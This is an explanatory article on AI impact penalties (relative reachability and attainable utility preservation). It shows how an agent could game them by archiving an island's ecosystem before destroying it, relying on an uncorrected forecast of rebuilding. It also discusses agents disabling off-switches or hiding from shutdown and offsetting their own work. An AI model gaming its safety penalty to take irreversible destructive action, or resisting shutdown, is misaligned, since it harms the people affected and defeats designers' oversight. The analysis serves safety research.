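# The backup loophole in reachability and attainable-utility impact penalties

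## What is an impact penalty, and how can a backup affect it?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent's actions change the world or what the agent could still do in it. It is meant to keep the agent from causing damage that nobody thought to forbid. Two well-known penalties measure damage largely by what the agent could still bring about afterwards, and a simple case shows why that might go wrong.

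Suppose someone tells an agent to end the suffering of the wild animals on an island. The agent could treat diseases, or limit births so that fewer young starve, but it finds that removing every animal is easiest. An impact penalty should be large for that plan. However, before removing the animals, the agent freezes cells and seeds, sequences genomes and surveys which species live where. Nobody has shown that anyone could rebuild the island from this material, but the penalty may still be small if the agent predicts that it could do so.

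An archive is the stored material and information. Reinstatement means rebuilding a functioning ecosystem from an archive, and it counts as demonstrated only once someone has done it and checked the result.

### Why designers penalise impact

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who works on impact penalties, defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent's objective did not require. She gave the usual example of a robot that is rewarded only for crossing a room and walks through a vase because it stands on the shortest path. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it.

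A designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the next room will contain something else. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call it impractical to penalise every bad effect explicitly, because each action can have so many. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain the difficulty by splitting the reward into two parts. One concerns the task, which the designer has thought about. The other concerns how the agent should treat everything else, and mistakes are more likely there because it has to cover whatever ought to stay as it is. A penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for this second part. It assumes that people have already arranged the environment more or less to their liking. That assumption fits the island a little less well, since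 whoever set the task thinks something about the island is bad, though they presumably did not want it emptied.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of making an omelette to explain why irreversible actions should be penalized rather than banned. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a ban would rule out the omelette however much somebody wanted it. A penalty lets the agent break the eggs when the task reward is large enough, but the few seconds saved by walking through the vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

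### The general form

Researchers usually define these penalties for an agent that acts in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, a description of everything the model includes about it. The agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to its next state, sometimes partly at random. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies value once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 per year, a reward that arrives in 50 years is worth about 0.61 times the same reward today. The agent can also take a "do nothing" action, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

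The agent's total reward at step *t* is then

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The resulting state is *s*ₜ₊₁, and *s*′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state it is compared with. The function *d* measures how far the resulting state deviates from the baseline, and β is a weight. Most proposals fit this form, as Lindner and colleagues note, and they differ in the baseline and in *d*. For relative reachability, *d* is the average reduction, relative to the baseline, in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced, instead measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary rewards.

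Setting the weight is mostly trial and error. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each test environment and kept the one that produced the best behaviour. According to Lindner and colleagues, designers commonly start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does what they want. They warn that a single step down can take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP and replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the agent runs.

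A backup lowers the deviation *d* without changing β. Suppose emptying the island earns the agent 10 more units of reward than the gentlest alternative, and the designer has set β so that the penalty for emptying it is 12. The agent then leaves the animals alive. If an archive halves the deviation, the penalty drops to 6 and emptying the island becomes the better plan. A designer who tuned β in tests where the agent could not archive anything would not see this change in behavior.

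### What the agent's result is compared with

The starting-state baseline is the state the agent started in. Using it makes the agent responsible for every change, including changes that other people cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt moving towards a hungry customer. The agent's task had nothing to do with the sushi. With this baseline, both relative reachability and the attainable utility measure led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the agent could not undo the sushi being eaten.

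The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. A known weakness is offsetting, where the agent collects its reward and then undoes its own work to return to the baseline.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. This can miss delayed damage, such as when an agent sets a vase on a moving belt and it has not broken yet. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. They compare the forecast after the action with the forecast after doing nothing. Their experiments favoured the stepwise baseline, but by the time of the AXRP interview Krakovna had changed her mind, because an agent gets no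 credit under this baseline for cleaning up after itself.

Outside toy environments, it can be hard to decide what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent driving a car round a bend does nothing, the car crashes. The island is an easier case because doing nothing means leaving it alone for a year.

### The island model

A small model is enough to work out how an archive affects each penalty. The island is either intact or emptied, and the agent either has an archive or does not, which gives four states. Each step is one year, and the island stays as it is unless the agent acts.

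| State | What the agent can do there, besides nothing |
|---|---|
| Intact, no archive (the start) | Archive the ecosystem (1 year); empty the island (1 year) |
| Intact, archive held | Empty the island (1 year); delete the archive (1 year) |
| Emptied, archive held | Attempt to rebuild (50 years); delete the archive (1 year) |
| Emptied, no archive | Nothing that changes the state |

Archiving needs a living ecosystem, so an agent that empties the island first can never make the archive. The agent can try to rebuild only once, with a 0.9 chance of success according to its own model. The attempt uses up the archive whether or not it succeeds. Success leaves an intact island with no archive, and failure leaves an emptied island that can't be rebuilt.

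The one-attempt rule is a fairly strict simplification. Genome sequences on a disk would survive a failed attempt, and two independent attempts at 0.9 each would give a 0.99 probability of at least one success. The 50 years and the 0.9 are also assumptions. The 0.9 is the agent's forecast, and the true chance could be anything, including zero.

The model also makes a less obvious assumption, that a successfully rebuilt island is in the same "intact" state as the original, although every animal on it would be a different animal. Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) explains why such a choice matters, using the example of a robot that hurries through a shallow pool and kicks a bucket of water into it. If people care only about having roughly that much water, the robot can undo the act by refilling the bucket from the pool. If the bucket held the last bathwater of somebody's dead husband,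 refilling it won't bring that water back. Whether the act is reversible depends on which differences people care about, and the robot cannot learn that by examining the water. A finer model of the island, with a separate state for the original animals, would make that state permanently unreachable once they were gone, whatever the archive held. But Armstrong concludes that if every such difference counted, nearly every act would be irreversible, and an agent that avoided all irreversible acts could do nothing at all. Any usable model therefore has to ignore some differences, and the four-state model ignores the ones that would stop a backup from counting as a way to restore the island.

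### The loophole

The size of the penalty depends on whether restoration is possible in the agent's own model, and an archive can make it possible there before anyone has restored anything.

In the island model, an agent that empties the island without an archive can never return to an intact one. An agent that archives first forecasts that it can. Archiving delays the task by one year, which reduces the task's value by about one per cent at a discount factor of 0.99. Even with no intent to deceive, an agent that compares plans by total reward can prefer "archive, then empty" to both "empty" and "leave the animals alone".

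Giving credit for a way back was a deliberate choice, and it made sense in the early tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small puzzle in which a box blocks the agent's path and the shortest route pushes it permanently into a corner. The paper defines the desired behaviour as reaching the goal while preserving the option to move the box back. The agent does not have to use that option. This is harmless in a gridworld, where boxes move when pushed and the agent could almost certainly move the box back. The way back is less certain in the island example because it depends on a prediction about 50 years of ecology.

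### How far others have described it

Searches found no paper on impact penalties that discusses an agent archiving an ecosystem and then destroying it. The review by Lindner and colleagues covers the open problems of baselines, deviation measures and weights, but not this case. The loophole is therefore derived from the published formulas, and no experiment has yet shown an agent using it, though closely related loopholes do exist.

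Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Krakovna about a vase that the agent breaks and then mends. She answered that discounting leaves some penalty, because mending takes time and so makes states with an intact vase harder to reach than if the robot had walked round it. This is right, but it assumes that the mending works, so the penalty covers only the delay. michaelcohen, a commenter on Armstrong's post, argued that for most goals that made use of the bucket's contents, the loss from spilling them is roughly the cost of recreating them, so AUP should protect an expensive mixture more than a cheap one. He meant this as a point in AUP's favour, but it also implies that an agent can lower the penalty by making the contents cheaper to recreate, or by believing that it has.

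Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) explains that agents can game such penalties by changing their own future options, because the penalties depend on what the agent could do in future. Armstrong's agents do this by restricting themselves and letting a helper machine act in their place. Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023) summarises the result as a way to avoid penalties for gaining abilities, but not penalties for losing them. An archive affects the penalties for losses by adding an ability to rebuild, which offsets the abilities the agent destroys in the penalty calculation.

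The closest match to this loophole is "ex ante offsetting", one of several tactics for gaming the penalty listed in Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the essay that first proposed AUP. In this tactic, early actions set up events that will shrink the penalty for later ones, as archiving before emptying does. As a defence, Turner suggests penalising any action that makes the agent's main goal no more attainable than doing nothing would. Archiving does nothing to end the animals' suffering, so the rule might well catch an agent that archives only to cut its penalty. It would also penalise an agent for making an archive that people would be glad to have. And it would miss the case where a conservation programme has already filled the freezers, because then the agent takes no suspicious step.

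Turner's essay also leaves open how likely it is that an inaccurate model of the world would allow high impact in practice. Turner leaned towards "not very likely", because an agent with a terrible model could hardly accomplish anything large unless someone had placed it near the means to do so. But the island agent's model is not terrible. The agent knows how to sequence a genome and clear an island, and it can be right about every step it takes. Its one error may concern the rebuilding, which it has never tried and might never have to try.

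## How does a stored copy lower a relative reachability penalty?

The higher the probability an agent assigns to being able to rebuild the island, the smaller its relative reachability penalty. Krakovna and colleagues first define how easily an agent can get from one state to another, then define the penalty as the average loss of that ease over all states.

### The formula

The reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* is

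$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here π is a policy, and *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y* under that policy. The discount factor γᵣ applies only to reachability, so a designer can set it separately from the task reward's discount factor. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the expected value, an average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and the maximum is taken over policies, so reachability is calculated for the policy that is best at getting to *y*. A state the agent already occupies has a reachability of 1. With γᵣ at 0.99, a state that is certainly ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If the agent can never reach *y*, *N* is infinite and the reachability is 0.

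Setting γᵣ to 1 removes the effect of delay. Reachability then becomes

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ P\left(N_\pi(x;y) < \infty\right)$$

which is the highest probability with which the agent can get to *y* at all, however long it takes. This is the undiscounted version.

Relative reachability compares the agent's actual state *s*ₜ with the baseline state *s*′ₜ:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

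*S* is the set of all states, and |*S*| is the number of states. For each state *s*, the formula subtracts its reachability now from its reachability in the baseline. Taking the maximum with 0 discards gains, so an agent cannot offset a lost state by making another easier to reach. The result lies between 0 (no option lost) and 1.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases that the agent can break. There are four states, depending on which vases are whole. Breaking one vase makes the two states in which it is whole unreachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking both makes three of the four states unreachable, which raises the penalty to 0.75.

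### The box test

This sensitivity to the amount of damage was the main advantage over an earlier measure, unreachability, which is 1 − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ). Unreachability depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Once it can't, the penalty is at its maximum and further damage doesn't increase it. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this a "what the hell effect".

In the gridworld with the box in the agent's path, the agent can push the box into the corner or to the right, where it stays movable. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting arrangement. The unreachability penalty is therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one. The relative reachability penalty is larger for the corner route, because the agent can no longer reach any state with the box somewhere else.

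In the 2018 experiments, a simple learning agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one point per move. Krakovna and colleagues scaled its performance so that the safe route scored 1 and the corner scored 0, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The agent scored 0 without a penalty and 0 with the unreachability penalty under all three baselines. With the relative reachability penalty, it scored close to 1 under all three.

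That is decent evidence for preferring relative reachability to unreachability, but it is not evidence about forecasts of recovery, because the agent counted a state as reachable only through moves it had already observed. This restriction also matters for repairing the penalty.

### The island, worked through

In the island model, the baseline is the starting state, because an island that the agent leaves alone stays intact. The first table gives the undiscounted reachability of each state, using the agent's forecast of a 0.9 chance of rebuilding. Each row is a state the agent might be in, and each column is a state it might want to reach.

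| Agent's state | Intact, no archive | Intact, archive held | Emptied, archive held | Emptied, no archive | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, no archive (baseline) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Intact, archive held | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Emptied, archive held | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Emptied, no archive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

An agent that empties the island without an archive can no longer reach three of the four states, so its penalty is 0.75. An agent that archives first loses only a tenth of the reachability of each intact state (it could rebuild the island and then archive it afresh), so its penalty is (0.1 + 0.1)/4, or 0.05. If rebuilding were certain to succeed, the two entries of 0.9 would be 1 and the penalty would be 0, the same as for leaving every animal alone.

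With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, the 50-year rebuild multiplies reachability by 0.99⁵⁰, which is about 0.605. Multiplying by the 0.9 chance gives 0.545.

| Agent's state | Intact, no archive | Intact, archive held | Emptied, archive held | Emptied, no archive | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, no archive (baseline) | 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Intact, archive held | 0.990 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.005 |
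| Emptied, archive held | 0.545 | 0.539 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.227 |
| Emptied, no archive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.743 |

The archive now cuts the penalty from about 0.74 to 0.23. Making the archive incurs a penalty of 0.005, only because the agent would need a year to delete it. The penalty is also 0.227 with the stepwise inaction baseline.

The archive lowers the penalty enough to change the agent's decision. In the earlier example, emptying the island earned 10 extra units of reward against a penalty of 12, which implies a β of about 16 with the discounted figures. The archive reduces that penalty to roughly 3.7, so the agent makes the archive and then empties the island. To prevent this, the designer would need a β of at least 44. In the undiscounted version with a 0.9 chance of success, β would have to be over 200. If the agent is certain of success, no value of β is large enough, because the penalty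 is β times 0.

Part of the reduction does not depend on rebuilding. Even if the agent knows that the archive is useless and gives rebuilding no chance of success, its undiscounted penalty is only 0.5, the same as for breaking one of two vases, because "emptied, archive held" is a state it can still reach. This is mostly an artefact of having so few states. If a larger model had a hundred states for the intact island, differing in details such as the number of seabirds and each reachable from the others, the penalty for emptying it would be 0.995 without an archive and 0.990 with a useless one. With an archive that the agent gives a 0.9 chance of working, the penalty would be 0.099. In a model with any detail, then, nearly all of the reduction comes from the agent's forecast that rebuilding will succeed.

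Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes relative reachability as protecting "desirable" states, although the original formula counts all states equally. If only the two intact states had any weight, the undiscounted penalty for emptying the island would be 1 without an archive and 0.1 with a trusted one. With these weights, merely owning an archive no longer lowers the penalty, but an archive that is expected to work still does.

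Naiff and Goel make the more general point about reachability measures that a sufficiently powerful agent can have a large impact and still keep its ability to reach its goals, because it has so many actions available. The island agent can do this without being especially powerful, since it needs only a freezer, a sequencer and a favourable forecast.

The low penalty has three separable causes. The formula may penalize delay only slightly or not at all. The state description may be too coarse to distinguish a rebuilt ecosystem from the original. The agent's model of recovery may be too optimistic and never be corrected.

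### Does discounting solve the problem?

One reply is that the discounted version of relative reachability already penalizes the delay in restoring a state. Krakovna gave this answer on AXRP when Filan asked about the mended vase. For example, if mending takes ten steps and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, the reachability of an intact vase falls from 1 to about 0.90, and the robot is penalized for the difference.

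For an agent that archives the island and then empties it, her answer comes down to one expression:

$$d = \frac{1+\gamma_r}{4}\left(1 - p\,\gamma_r^{\,T}\right)$$

where *p* is the forecast chance of success and *T* is the number of years that rebuilding takes. With *p* at 0.9 and *T* at 50, the result depends heavily on the discount factor.

| Discount factor per year | Penalty without an archive | Penalty with an archive | Reduction |
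|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undiscounted) | 0.750 | 0.050 | 93% |
| 0.999 | 0.749 | 0.072 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.743 | 0.227 | 69% |
| 0.95 | 0.713 | 0.454 | 36% |

Krakovna is right that some penalty remains. But with a discount factor of 0.999 a year and a 50-year recovery, it is less than a tenth of what it would have been without the copy, and it isn't obvious why a designer should pick 0.99 instead. The 0.99 figure comes from gridworlds, where an episode might last 20 steps, and it has no natural translation into years. If one step were a decade, 0.99 per step would leave 0.95 of the value after 50 years, almost exactly what 0.999 a year leaves. The actual recovery time matters just as much, and it could be much longer or shorter than 50 years.

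A designer could discount more heavily to raise the penalty when rebuilding is slow, but this lowers the penalty for losing states that were already slow to reach. The loss of a state can never add more to the penalty than that state's reachability in the baseline. Suppose the island has a young forest that will take 200 years to mature. The mature forest has a reachability of about 0.13 with a discount factor of 0.99 a year and 0.00004 with a factor of 0.95, so under the heavier discount an agent could permanently prevent the forest from maturing and incur almost no penalty for that loss.

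Designers also have a reason to turn discounting off altogether. In one of the gridworlds used by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. With the inaction baseline, the discounted penalty led to offsetting: the agent put the vase back on the belt once it had its reward. The undiscounted penalty didn't lead to this, because moving a vase is reversible and so incurs no penalty. Undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline was among the combinations that did best across their tests, and it is the version in which a trusted archive works best for the island agent. Krakovna later argued on AXRP that the problem in the conveyor-belt case was the task reward, which should be given for the vase being intact rather than for the act of rescuing it. If designers can reliably write task rewards that well, they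 can keep the discount.

Even a well-chosen discount adjusts only for delay. In the expression above, *p* and *T* appear only in the product *p*γᵣᵀ, so a lower chance of success affects the penalty in the same way as a longer delay. With γᵣ at 0.99 per year, a 0.9 chance of success in 50 years counts the same as certain success in about 60. If the true chance is 0, the discounted penalty should have been 0.50 instead of 0.23, and changing γᵣ would not correct the forecast of *p*.

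### When is a rebuilt island the same state?

All of these figures depend on counting a rebuilt island as "intact". In Armstrong's bucket example, restoring a rough quantity of water was easy, and restoring a dead husband's bathwater was impossible. The essay also describes an intermediate case, in which somebody had balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, so restoring it would be possible but take a lot of difficult work.

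People might likewise have different standards for restoring an island. They might want roughly the same list of species, an ecosystem that works as the old one did, or the particular animals that lived there. The four-state model fits the first standard best.

A finer model can separate the original island from a rebuilt one, which gives six states: original, rebuilt or emptied, each with or without an archive. In the undiscounted version with a 0.9 chance of success, the penalty for emptying the island is 0.80 without an archive and 0.33 after archiving. The penalty with an archive is therefore more than six times the 0.05 of the coarser model. It's still well below 0.80 because the rebuilt states also count as options, and the archive keeps them reachable. The archive fails to lower the penalty only if all the weight goes on the two original states, in which case the penalty is 1 with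 or without it.

Someone has to choose those weights and distinctions, because the formula can't. In her reply to Armstrong's essay, Krakovna accepted that a measure with no information about human preferences could not tell a valuable bucket from a worthless one. She thought designers could supply some of that information through weights, possibly inferred from how people have arranged the world. On AXRP she said the state description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that people's reward function depends on. This rule seems sensible, but it requires designers to know whether people value the particular animals before they build the model. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system may do better by changing its own features, in which case designers would lose control over how coarse those features are. An island agent could then end up with a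 description that merges original and rebuilt ecosystems, even though no one chose it.

Krakovna and colleagues also give a version of reachability for large state spaces, where an agent may be unable to reach a given state exactly but able to reach one like it. This version gives partial credit of *e* to the power −δ, where δ is the distance between the two states. A rebuilt island at a distance of 0.1 from the original would earn about 90% of the credit for full restoration, and one at a distance of 1 would earn about 37%. The credit therefore depends on how δ is measured. A rebuilt island might be very close to the original if δ compares species lists, but as far from it as bare rock if δ compares which individual animals are alive.

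In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Donald Hobson tried to define reversibility without asking what people value. He gave the robot one hour to act and a second hour in which it could undo what it did. An action counts as reversible if some action in the second hour would approximately reverse it, even if the robot never takes that action. "Approximately" means that good descriptive measures of the world end up close to where they would have been if the robot had done nothing. Hobson considers a measure good if it stays useful for prediction, as the total energy of a solar system does. A scrambled code computed from the position of every object is a bad measure because it soon becomes useless for prediction. Kicking over a bucket of carefully balanced water meant for a nuclear reactor would count as irreversible, because the resulting explosion would change many good measures.

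Armstrong objected that what people regard as acceptably similar doesn't follow physical measures of this kind, and that for the widow any change to the bathwater is irreversible. Hobson called his own definition a rough sketch and said he would not be surprised if nothing along these lines worked.

One useful feature of Hobson's definition in the island case is its deadline. A 50-year rebuild fails completely if the deadline is shorter than 50 years. But if the deadline is longer, the definition only requires that a reverse action exist, and the agent again has to rely on its own model to judge whether one does.

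*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical test of whether two states are the same. It studies whether computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, can return a machine to an earlier state after a mistake. Comparing screenshots can falsely indicate success, for instance when a hidden configuration file has changed but the screen looks identical. The paper therefore counts two states as the same only if the same later actions lead to the same outcomes from both, and it checks this by replaying the rest of the task. The full test agreed better with human judgement than a version without the replay, with an average win rate of 63%.

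A species survey, like a screenshot, can miss details that affect what happens later. A rebuilt island could match the survey and still respond differently to the next drought because of an unrecorded soil organism. The standard Bang and colleagues use would detect that difference, but they can rerun a recorded sequence of clicks on a machine that behaves the same way each time, whereas nobody can replay the next fifty years on an island that no longer exists.

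### A forecast that nothing corrects

Even with a fixed discount and a good state description, the penalty still depends on *p*, which the agent itself supplies. Naiff and Goel stress that any real-world agent computes its impact in its own world model, which is bound to be imperfect. They also see an incentive for the agent to alter that model so that it "believes" its impact is low, and they found little research on either problem. The island can be at risk even if the agent distorts nothing deliberately. If the agent compares many plans and its forecasts of recovery contain errors in both directions, it will more often choose plans whose recovery it overestimates, because they look better than they are.

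*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) shows how such errors arise in planners that predict the result of a sequence of actions and pick the sequence that seems to end nearest the goal. In its example, a direct route takes 10 steps but crosses thin ice, and half the time the agent falls through and is stuck for the rest of a 50-step episode. The direct route therefore takes 30 steps on average, while a detour takes 20. A planner that looks at a single predicted future still chooses the ice. Its model was trained to minimise squared error, so it predicts the average of crossing and falling, which matches neither outcome and shows no fall. A similar model of the island might predict something like an ecosystem nine-tenths restored, when the island would actually end up either living or dead.

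Chowdhury and colleagues found a second error in planners that use a symmetric distance, which is the same in both directions. Falling through the ice takes one step, so these planners count climbing out as one step too. Relative reachability avoids both errors in principle, because its formula includes the probability of failure and allows *R*(*x*;*y*) to differ from *R*(*y*;*x*). In practice, its accuracy is limited by the model used to estimate these values.

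Their own planner learns that an outcome is irreversible when no recorded episode recovers from it. Training raises estimated travel times unless an observed step keeps them low, so the planner estimates a long travel time for any return that nobody has seen. The island agent, by contrast, assigns a 0.9 chance to restoring the island from an archive, even though nobody has seen that happen.

More training would not necessarily fix this. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) proposes a separate evaluator for agents that set their own target states, so that impossible targets can be rejected. But it also reports that an improperly trained evaluator can have its own delusions about what is feasible, and that scaling up training does not simply remove them. An agent with such an evaluator may keep favouring impossible targets.

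An agent usually finds out when a forecast is wrong. If it expects a door to open and the door is locked, it fails to get through and can learn from that. But a forecast about rebuilding the island lowers the penalty when the agent empties the island, and the agent's task never requires it to rebuild anything. A false forecast of 0.9 therefore produces the same rewards as a true one, and the same low penalty in the designers' records, which might wrongly reassure them. Asked on AXRP how her research could do harm, Krakovna named a false sense of security, in which designers leave out other safeguards and rely on an impact measure that an agent has found a way to game.

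An agent could check its forecast on the island itself only by emptying the island first, and under the one-attempt rule the check would use up the archive. It could test the method on a smaller, less valuable site, but it would have little reason to spend 50 years doing so because the penalty is already calculated using the forecast.

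## Does a backup also lower an attainable utility penalty?

A backup also lowers an AUP penalty, for much the same reason. An agent that expects it can rebuild the island also expects to do fairly well at any auxiliary goal that needs a living ecosystem. The size of the reduction depends on which auxiliary goals the designer chooses.

### The formula

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, build the penalty from action values, written *Q*. For an auxiliary reward *R*ᵢ, the value *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect by taking action *a* in state *s* and then pursuing *R*ᵢ as well as possible. The penalty adds up how far the action moves these values from where doing nothing (∅) would leave them:

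$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Auxiliary rewards have no natural unit, so the formula divides the penalty by a scaling term. The usual choice is the agent's total ability to pursue the set after doing nothing:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

At each step, the agent's full reward is

$$R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{PENALTY}}{\text{SCALE}}$$

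where *R* is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight, called β in the general form. If an action leaves the agent unable to earn anything on any auxiliary reward, the fraction is 1 and the agent pays λ.

The absolute value means that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better at something people want, because an agent can also gain by avoiding shutdown. Suppose designers are about to switch the agent off. It can't earn any auxiliary reward once it is off, so hiding from them would raise all its auxiliary values. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't penalize hiding.

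### The 2019 experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. It earned a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it caused the side effect that the level tested for, the researchers subtracted 2 from its score, but the agent did not observe this penalty.

| Level | Side effect to avoid | AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
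|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who paces back and forth | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Correction | Disabling the agent's own off-switch | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

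The auxiliary set contained 30 rewards, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. The discount factor was 0.996 and the penalty weight was 0.67. Nobody had told the agent that crates or people mattered, yet as few as five random rewards were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate level. Turner and colleagues took this as support for their guess that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together.

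Relative reachability failed the off-switch level because it counts only losses, and a version of AUP that counted only losses failed it too. The inaction baseline caused the vase failure. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. The results are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for auxiliary goals themselves.

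A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without planning ahead, also failed the off-switch level because it penalized disabling the switch too little. For example, if the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, when it should be about 250. The planning version avoided this by comparing forecasts that ran several steps further.

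The planning agents also had perfect models of their levels, so they never forecast a recovery that could not happen. These experiments therefore could not have revealed the problem with the island.

### The island with one auxiliary reward

Suppose the only auxiliary reward gives 1 for each year that ends with the ecosystem intact, and the designer keeps the 2019 settings, with one step per year. An agent could collect 250 if it leaves the island alone, and nothing if it empties the island without an archive. The loss and the scaling term are both 250, so the penalty is the full 0.67.

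An agent that holds an archive could start rebuilding after emptying the island. It would earn nothing on this reward for 50 years and then have a 0.9 chance of an intact island for good. That is worth 0.9 × 0.996⁵⁰ × 250, or about 184. The loss falls to 66 and the penalty to 0.67 × 66/250, or about 0.18. In general, the penalty with an archive is

$$\lambda\left(1 - p\,\gamma^{T}\right)$$

where *p* is again the forecast chance of success and *T* the number of years that rebuilding takes. The same factor, 1 − *p*γᵀ, appeared in the discounted relative reachability penalty, so AUP has the same weakness: a false forecast of *p* goes straight into the result. If the true chance of rebuilding is zero, the penalty should have been 0.67.

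The archive changes the agent's decision whenever emptying the island earns between 0.18 and 0.67 more than the gentlest alternative.

AUP does not penalize the agent for making the archive, even though the archive gives it a new ability to rebuild the ecosystem. The auxiliary value stays the same because, while the ecosystem is intact, the best way to earn this reward is to leave the island alone, which is worth 250 with or without frozen cells in storage.

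This is partly because nothing threatens the model island except the agent. If an eruption had a 1% chance each year of wiping out the wildlife, an archive stored elsewhere would be worth having, and AUP would count it as a gain. The penalty for making it would still be only about 0.005, because the formula compares archiving this year with doing nothing this year, and an agent that does nothing can still archive next year. One-step comparisons showed the same weakness in the off-switch level.

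AUP does protect the archive once the island is empty. Deleting the archive would then reduce the remaining auxiliary value from roughly 184 to zero and incur the full penalty of 0.67.

### Which goals go in the set?

These figures assume that the one auxiliary reward is about the ecosystem. Other sets give very different results.

| Auxiliary set | Penalty for emptying without an archive | Penalty with an archive |
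|---|---|---|
| One reward for an intact ecosystem | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| The same reward plus 29 that ignore wildlife | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| Random rewards over the four states | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| One reward for a particular tortoise being alive on the island | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the 29 extra rewards each give 1 a year whatever happens to the island. They add nothing to the penalty, but they make the scaling term 30 times larger. A designer could raise λ to compensate, but that would also raise the penalty for everything that does affect the other 29 goals. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could collect no more auxiliary reward. With λ above 1, it therefore never finished a level.

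The third row uses the same kind of random rewards as Turner and colleagues, applied to the island and averaged over many draws. It assumes that a half-rebuilt island gives the same reward as an emptied one with an archive. Even without an archive, the penalty is well below 0.67, because many of the random rewards are higher for an empty island. With an archive, the penalty is about a sixth of that.

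Only the tortoise reward is unaffected by the archive. A rebuilt island might have tortoises, but not that one. However, a designer can't write this reward in the four-state model, where rebuilt and original islands are the same state. A result in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* shows why this matters. Take two states that the agent can certainly travel between, in either direction, within *k* steps. For any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, the values of the two states differ by at most

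$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose the agent is certain that rebuilding would work. It needs 50 years to rebuild the island and one more to archive it again, so *k* is 51 and the bound is about 46 out of a possible 250. By the same reasoning, no set of auxiliary rewards could push the scaled penalty above about 0.12. Adding more or better goals won't close the loophole as long as the state description treats the rebuilt island as the original.

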